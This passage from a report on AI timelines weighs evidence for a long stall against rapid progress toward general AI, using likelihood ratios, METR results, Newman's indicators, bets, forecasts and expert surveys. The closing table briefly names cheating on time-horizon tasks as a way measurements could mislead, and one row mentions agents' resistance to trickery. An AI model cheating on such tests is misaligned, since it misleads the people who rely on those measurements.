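Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, draws a narrower conclusion from METR's report in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He argues that if extra AI labour has already doubled the pace, a shortage of compute for experiments can't be as tight a limit as some economists believed. The shortage could still become a tight limit later, especially if some algorithms show their benefits only in ever larger training runs. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but isn't confident about that, and a year is a small part of the twenty years a long stall requires.

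### Research without a clear right answer

Both companies' figures mostly concern well-specified work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested something closer to the whole job. AI agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the agents' results and rejected both.

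The answers were not online, and both questions were tractable, since people had made progress on them. But two cases make a very small sample, and an author may judge an answer harshly because it differs from his own. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's test suite on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This counts against the two-part S-curve of Ge and colleagues, which predicted that progress would begin to level off in July. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff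 found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Thane Ruthenis and other critics of current techniques would expect these failures. But the failures may be temporary, and METR could help settle whether they are by publishing how close each failed design came to being useful.

### Results that would be surprising in a stall

If current techniques had stopped improving by early 2026, agents at OpenAI should not have doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks by October. Better choice of tasks might explain some of that rise, but probably not all of it, because benchmark scores also rose over those months. If techniques had stalled, a doubled rate of progress at Anthropic would be more surprising still, and even the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old pace, would be odd.

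All of this could happen even if the ceiling were a few years away. Researchers approaching a limit could still write code faster and improve scores on checkable tasks, and the loop would weaken only as the remaining problems came to depend on judgement. We would expect the flat 80 per cent horizon, the rejected papers and the useless evaluations on the way to such a limit, but also on the way to general AI if judgement and reliability improve later than coding does.

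The philosopher Dan Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that people who expect superintelligence soon are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction (*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, 2026). Most of the evidence on productivity fits this view well. Slow adoption, human review and scarce compute can slow explosive progress to steady progress, but they give little reason to expect twenty years without general AI.

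The origin of new ideas would be better evidence. iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on the later stages of training and on safety credited people with all of them. But some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. If current techniques can't form new concepts, such contributions should remain rare and minor, however much code the agents write. These reports are anecdotes for now, but a company could record who or what first proposed each improvement it kept, and publish the AI share every few months.

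## Observations that would separate the two outcomes

A record of who proposed each improvement would help distinguish a long stall from rapid progress, because it should look very different in each case. Most AI news, such as higher benchmark scores and bigger data centres, helps little because it is likely in both cases, at least for a few years.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an observation E is

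LR = P(E | long stall) / P(E | rapid progress),

where rapid progress means general AI within about ten years. Multiplying the odds on a long stall by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × LR.

An observation counts for a long stall over rapid progress if it is more likely under a stall, and against a stall if it is less likely. If it is equally likely under both, it doesn't change the odds between them. General AI could also arrive in between, in 10 to 20 years, but the same rule would still apply to the odds between the other two outcomes.

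One quite informative test, proposed by Dwarkesh Patel, is whether AI agents can do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including tracking down receipts on different websites, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He bets on 2028 for this in a passage thezvi quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 4 on a long stall, or 20 per cent if she ignores outcomes between a stall and rapid progress. She thinks agents have a 60 per cent chance of passing by the end of 2028 under rapid progress, but only 15 per cent in a long stall.

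If agents pass, the ratio is 0.15/0.60, or one quarter, and her odds of a long stall fall to 1 to 16, a probability of 6 per cent. If they fail, the ratio is 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1, and her probability rises to 35 per cent.

Another saturated benchmark would be weaker evidence, because developers can train for a popular test. She might put the probability of saturation at 98 per cent under rapid progress and 90 per cent in a long stall. The ratio is 0.92, which would lower her probability of a stall only from 20 per cent to 19.

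The easiest way to go wrong is to count related results as separate evidence. Suppose a new model does well on five programming and mathematics tests, and each result alone would have a ratio of one half. Multiplying all five gives 1/32 and cuts the probability of a long stall from 20 per cent to below 1. But if one round of training produced all five results, then after the first success the other four were nearly certain either way. With a probability of 97 per cent for each under rapid progress and 95 per cent in a long stall, the combined ratio is

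0.5 × (0.95/0.97)⁴ ≈ 0.46,

and her probability falls only to about 10 per cent. Since most benchmarks rank models in much the same order, the second calculation is usually closer to the truth.

Some sceptics go further and give a whole body of evidence a ratio of 1. In a discussion included in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a critic named Witkin was asked how far METR's chart of time horizons should change people's views, and answered that "the proper update is zero". That would be right only if the chart would have looked the same whether or not AI was improving at useful work. Bad measurement can bring a ratio close to 1, but people would surely have cited a chart that went flat in 2025 as evidence of a stall, so a rising chart must count at least slightly against one.

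### Steve Newman's slow and fast scenarios

Evidence is easier to judge fairly when someone has said beforehand what to look for. In January 2025, Steve Newman, a programmer whose start-up became Google Docs, described the slowest and the fastest future he could argue for and listed public signs that would distinguish them (*Are we on the brink of AGI?*, Newman 2025). He defined AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95 per cent of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet. This is stricter than this report's definition of general AI, because much economic activity is physical.

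In the slow scenario, making models and datasets larger brings much smaller gains than before. Reasoning models keep improving, but mostly on self-contained tasks with a clear right answer, and problems that take people more than a few hours prove especially hard. Getting further requires breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, which come only every few years. AI helps researchers look for them about twice as fast. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but the world order is much the same.

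In the fast scenario, synthetic data replaces scarce human text, so developers can turn extra compute directly into progress. AI designs and runs a huge number of experiments, some of which lead to unexpected discoveries. New methods let models learn as they work and keep useful notes, and in 2026 agents become useful to firms and consumers.

Even then, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028. Going from GPT-4 to o3 had taken about 22 months and, by his count, one major breakthrough. He thought AGI needed several more, so he expected it to take at least twice as long, until about September 2028 at the earliest.

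*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, posted on LessWrong, argues that if AGI were only a few years away, 2025 should bring major progress on many of its listed indicators, and there should be major progress on "more or less all of them in 2026". Slow and unreliable progress on several would be strong evidence that AGI was not imminent.

Neither scenario is a long stall. The slow one runs only to 2035, when breakthroughs are still arriving every few years. Newman's signs were therefore designed to distinguish AGI before about 2030 from AGI later, and they are less useful for telling whether "later" means 2036 or 2056.

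### How Newman's view has changed

By August 2025 Newman had become more doubtful about agents. His article *GPT-5* (2025), in his newsletter Second Thoughts, describes an experiment called AI Village, in which leading models had a week to complete as many computer games as they could. GPT-5 spent its playing time on Minesweeper, apparently without seeing the board properly, and its moves were probably no better than random. It also spent about five hours trying to share a spreadsheet. Newman concluded that "robust real-world capability is still years away", although he saw no sign of a general slowdown.

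Three months later, in *Hyperproductivity*, Newman (2025) described small teams of programmers who leave all the direct work to agents and spend their own time improving the agents' tools, often with help from those same tools. His confidence that full automation of software engineering was years away was "shaken, but not yet broken". He remained cautious because the teams were working on small, new projects, they chose tasks that suited their tools, and their members were exceptional to begin with. He suggested watching for the same methods in large, old codebases, in work other than programming, and inside the leading AI companies.

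The last of those has at least partly happened, given that Anthropic's contributors now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Newman has changed his own habits too. In *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, he describes about 15 software projects that he builds with AI on evenings and weekends. One reads all his messages and shows him only the urgent ones. But he doesn't let agents answer his email, partly because he considers the technology "totally insecure and broken if you trust it with anything". He is puzzled that so few people seem to have been harmed.

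### His indicators in December 2026

Newman's list can be divided into ten indicators. He did not set numerical thresholds, so the grades below involve some judgement.

| What Newman expected on a fast path | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving in mathematics, science and programming | Met | OpenAI reports 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath |
| The same training works for tasks without a clear right answer | Partly met | OpenAI reports gains in professional work, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful |
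| AI does work that needs information from many places, beyond a single chat | Partly met | OpenAI reports 72.6% on a test of computer use, but its agents' success on research requests ranges from 25% to 79% by type |
| Fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to trickery | Partly met | Newman told Cognitive Revolution that developers keep reporting better resistance, but he still won't trust agents with his email |
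| Wide adoption of agents that pursue goals for hours | Partly met | McKinsey finds 40% of large firms scaling up agents |
| People hand over longer and longer tasks | Met | OpenAI's researchers delegate tasks of 4–8 hours, and agents complete 35% of them |
| Use spreads beyond early adopters because AI adapts as a new employee would | Not met | In McKinsey's survey, the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37% |
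| A larger model brings a broad advance, preferably by the end of 2025 | Met, but late | GPT-4.5 disappointed in 2025, and OpenAI then reported a much lower prediction error in 2026 |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Met | The AI Index, as cited by Corsummit, has the world's AI compute growing 3.3-fold a year |
| At least one fundamentally new technique each year | Not met | The AI100 panel sees the frontier moving towards longer reasoning, a method from 2024 |

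The last grade is the most debatable. In a footnote, Newman allowed that a breakthrough might come from steady improvement that crosses a threshold rather than from a new method. Many programmers experienced something like that at the end of 2025. Simon Willison (2026), a well-known developer, felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 marked an "inflection point". But when Newman summed up his test, he asked for more than an impressive model. He wanted a new technique, preferably one that enabled learning on the job or robust work over several hours. Agents have improved a lot at the second of these without a new technique.

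AI could also fail to spread beyond early adopters for reasons other than the technology. Newman said that inertia and regulation would count as slow progress only if they held back AI development itself. But he added that firms should have to adapt less to use a truly flexible system.

Four of the ten are met, four are partly met and two are not, well short of "more or less all". The slow scenario doesn't fit well either. Its estimate that AI would roughly double research speed is close to METR's finding at Anthropic, and its expectation that gains would be largest on self-contained tasks has held up. But Claude Opus 4.6 passed the barrier of "a few hours" in February 2026, and investment has grown instead of shrinking.

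The indicators that have been met mostly concern clean tasks and inputs, and the others mostly concern messy work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work among four big unresolved questions in forecasting AGI, and calls the year's evidence "less decisive than it looks at first glance". Researchers still study messy work mostly through odd experiments, such as simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager.

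A mixed scorecard can lower the probability of both extremes. Suppose someone began with 30 per cent on AGI before 2030, 50 per cent on AGI from 2030 through 2046, and 20 per cent on a long stall. If she thinks a result this mixed had a 15 per cent chance of occurring in the first case, 50 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third, her new probabilities are 13, 75 and 12 per cent. Other reasonable inputs would give different numbers, but only unusual ones would make this scorecard strong evidence for a long stall.

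### The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage

At the end of 2024, the sceptic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed a bet on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel.

Seven of the tasks are things that skilled people do routinely or could learn to do:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately
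- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably build bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description
- turn arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

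The other three are to write Pulitzer-worthy books, write Oscar-worthy screenplays, and make Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win, so he needs at least one of the prize-level achievements even if AI does everything else. He could therefore lose even if a system took over a large share of office work. If we give him a 25 per cent chance of winning under rapid progress and 3 per cent in a long stall, his victory would be 0.12 times as likely in a stall as under rapid progress, while Marcus's would be only about 1.3 times as likely. A win for Marcus would therefore raise a 20 per cent probability of a long stall to only 24 per cent.

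With a year to go, the video game task looks within reach because GPT-6 Astra matched people on the small games of ARC-AGI-3, though commercial games are far larger. OpenAI's manuscripts with machine-checked proofs are a good sign for the mathematics task, but they don't show that AI can convert an arbitrary proof from the literature. Writing bug-free code may be the hardest of the ordinary tasks, because it demands reliability, where agents have improved least. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof survives review, it is probably the best candidate for the discovery task. The judges would have to decide whether it involved little enough human help, given that people chose the problem and had nearly solved it with related methods.

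### AI 2027 and other forecasts with dates

*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, published in April 2025, in which AI progresses month by month until it far surpasses people. Its authors have since compared it with events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that reality seems to be moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario. If reality moves at a fraction v of the predicted speed, an event comes after

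actual wait = predicted wait / v.

The scenario has AI outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, this would take about 26 months, until around the end of May 2027. At 70 per cent, it would take about 33 months, until around the end of 2027.

Forecasters who grade their own forecast may be too kind to it, and the steps still to come are the ones sceptics doubt most. But the method can also reveal a stall. If current techniques are reaching their limits, v should fall each time they repeat the grading, because fewer of the later events will have happened close to the predicted schedule.

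Progress can be slower than the *AI 2027* scenario and still be consistent with its authors' forecasts. The scenario described roughly the future they considered most likely, but their median forecast was later. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail. For example, the most common wait for a bus can be two minutes even though half of all waits exceed five. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* says that several newspapers reported a misleading delay because they compared the old most-likely date with a newer median.

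These forecasters also use a milestone that outsiders could in principle check. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the next update moved the team's dates slightly earlier again. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a deliberate pause would not prove them wrong.

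Other forecasters have moved in both directions. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, became less inclined to expect very fast progress. Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* explains that most routes to fully automated AI research before 2028 now seemed to need a trend-breaking advance. The following year, Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to a little below 30. That change implies a likelihood ratio of a little over 2 in favour of early automation, which is fairly modest for a year that many people found astonishing.

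Greenblatt also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete half of certain software tasks that take people years or even decades. He meant reasonably difficult tasks that are easy to check and don't need many new ideas. METR's standard suite can't measure tasks that long, so nobody can yet say whether he was right.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Within about two months, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) said that her predictions about software engineering "already feel much too conservative". Nearer the slow end of the range, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions and only eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Its median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research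 and development is late 2032, if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates.

Agreement between these forecasters is weaker evidence than it appears, perhaps equivalent to one and a half independent forecasts rather than four. METR's simple model is based on the AI Futures model, whose original version relied on METR's time horizons, and Cotra judged her own predictions partly by the same measurements. If those measurements overstate progress in ordinary work, all the forecasts are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

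One optimistic forecast can be checked very soon. In the comments on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a reader gave a 20 per cent chance that by January 2027 AI would help an AI company's researchers as much as if they all worked ten times faster. Nothing published so far supports a gain that large. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has about doubled is not directly comparable, because progress also depends on compute, and doubling its pace may take much more than twice the labour. If the tenfold gain doesn't arrive by then, that should change expectations little, since the forecast already considered it unlikely.

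### What the surveys asked

Both sides often cite surveys of experts, but the results depend heavily on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs LEAP, a panel of more than 300 experts. The institute gave the panel three scenarios for the end of 2030. An AI counted only if it was as reliable as a 2025 professional and cost no more.

In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and arranges a family holiday as well as a good travel agent. Household robots can make coffee, but they do it slowly. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer, outperforms any software engineer, does years of research in weeks and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between the two.

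Experts forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert expected 23 per cent to choose the rapid scenario and 28 per cent the slow one, leaving about half for the moderate one. The institute first presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that the survey's percentages for each scenario are predicted shares of a vote rather than probabilities. An expert who is 99 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose the slow scenario answers "30", and so does one who is only 51 per cent sure. Similarly, an election forecast may give a candidate 55 per cent of the vote and a 90 per cent chance of winning. The institute accepted the point and now reports that the average expert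 thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

The critic's other complaint, which is more relevant to a long stall, is that even the slow scenario requires a good deal of progress from 2025, and no option describes AI standing still. Someone who expected a complete halt had to choose the slow scenario, along with everyone who expected moderate gains. One of the survey's designers replied that "best matching" covers outcomes outside the range, that the question was never meant to capture extremes, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. That is a fair defence of the survey, but it also means that the 28 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of a stall.

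In an earlier survey of AI researchers, the median date for general AI differed by 69 years depending on whether the question was about all "tasks" or all "occupations". The designer from the institute thinks it is reasonable to treat these as different questions, but a gap that large suggests that many respondents have no settled view.

The institute's later survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked about AGI more directly. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it came by then. Superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records on other questions, said 2047. Combining the expert figures gives only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. A long stall that began now would end in 2046, so the survey appears to be the strongest support for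 a long stall from any large group of experts.

The definition explains part of it. AI has to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system could do most office work cheaply and still not meet the definition because of one profession. The panel also has a record of underestimating progress in the areas people can measure. In its first survey, 23 per cent of experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but Astra nearly did so on the hardest tier in September 2026. The institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert's forecast is substantially too slow. The experts could still be wrong about benchmarks and right about everything else, which is roughly what critics of current techniques would predict.

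In a widely quoted survey of 475 people, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The question was only about scaling, not about when AGI might arrive. A researcher who expects a new method to produce AGI in 2031 would have agreed with the majority. The result supports the claim that the methods of early 2025 will fall short of AGI, but not the claim that no successor will reach it.

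Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, considers a stall possible but unlikely. This view is common among researchers who worry about rapid progress, but it would be more useful as a probability, since people use "unlikely" for anything from 5 to 30 per cent.

### Ten observations to watch

The strongest evidence for a stall would be flat scores on a measure without a ceiling, across two generations of models, despite at least a tenfold increase in training compute. The scores would have to come from several companies, because any one company can make a mistake. If a long stall is coming, the chance of seeing this result by the end of 2028 might be only 50 per cent, because the stall could begin at a higher level of capability. Under rapid progress the chance might be 10 per cent, since a new method could still arrive after scores went flat. The ratio of these chances is 5, so the result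 would raise a 20 per cent probability of a long stall to 56 per cent. If scores kept rising instead, the ratio would be 0.56 and the probability would fall to 12 per cent.

Even a clear plateau would mainly support the shortfall claim. Evidence for the no-successor claim has to accumulate over years as well-funded alternatives fail, so the last row of the table has the latest date. The dates and thresholds are suggestions, except where the table names a forecaster.

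| What to measure | In a long stall | Under rapid progress | By when | What could mislead | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index over two generations with ten times the compute | Almost flat | Up at least 14 points a year | End of 2028 | Pauses, unreleased models | Rising about 16 points a year up to September |
| 50% time horizon on private tasks | Levels off within a few doublings | About 350 hours or more | End of 2028 | Cheating, too few long tasks | Unreliable above 16 hours |
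| 80% time horizon on companies' own research requests | Under an hour | A working day or more | End of 2028 | Impossible requests, changes in what people delegate | About 16 minutes at OpenAI, by Naam's estimate |
| An agent's work after six months in a job, compared with its first week | Little lasting improvement | Improves about as much as a new employee | End of 2029 | Updates from the developer that look like learning | No good public test |
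| A small firm's taxes, from start to finish | A person still has to rescue the agent | As good as a competent manager | 2028 (Patel) | Software built only for taxes | Not yet demonstrated |
| Gains in law or planning after extra training in mathematics alone | Small | Large | End of 2027 | Other subjects hidden in the training data | No company has published this |
| Time that a new test of unfamiliar problems stays below 90% | Gets longer, despite heavy spending | Stays under a year | The next two tests | Training on the format, specially built software | 16 months for ARC-AGI-2, then about half a year for ARC-AGI-3 |
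| Share of important research ideas first proposed by AI | Stays near zero | A third or more | End of 2029 | Companies judge their own ideas | People still have most of them at OpenAI |
| Automated Coder | Absent well after 2032 | Appears around 2028 | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Pauses, reluctance to dismiss staff | Not reached |
| New methods as important as reasoning training | None, or none that help outside checkable tasks | At least one every few years | End of 2034 | Relabelling small improvements, secrecy | None that is clearly comparable since 2024 |
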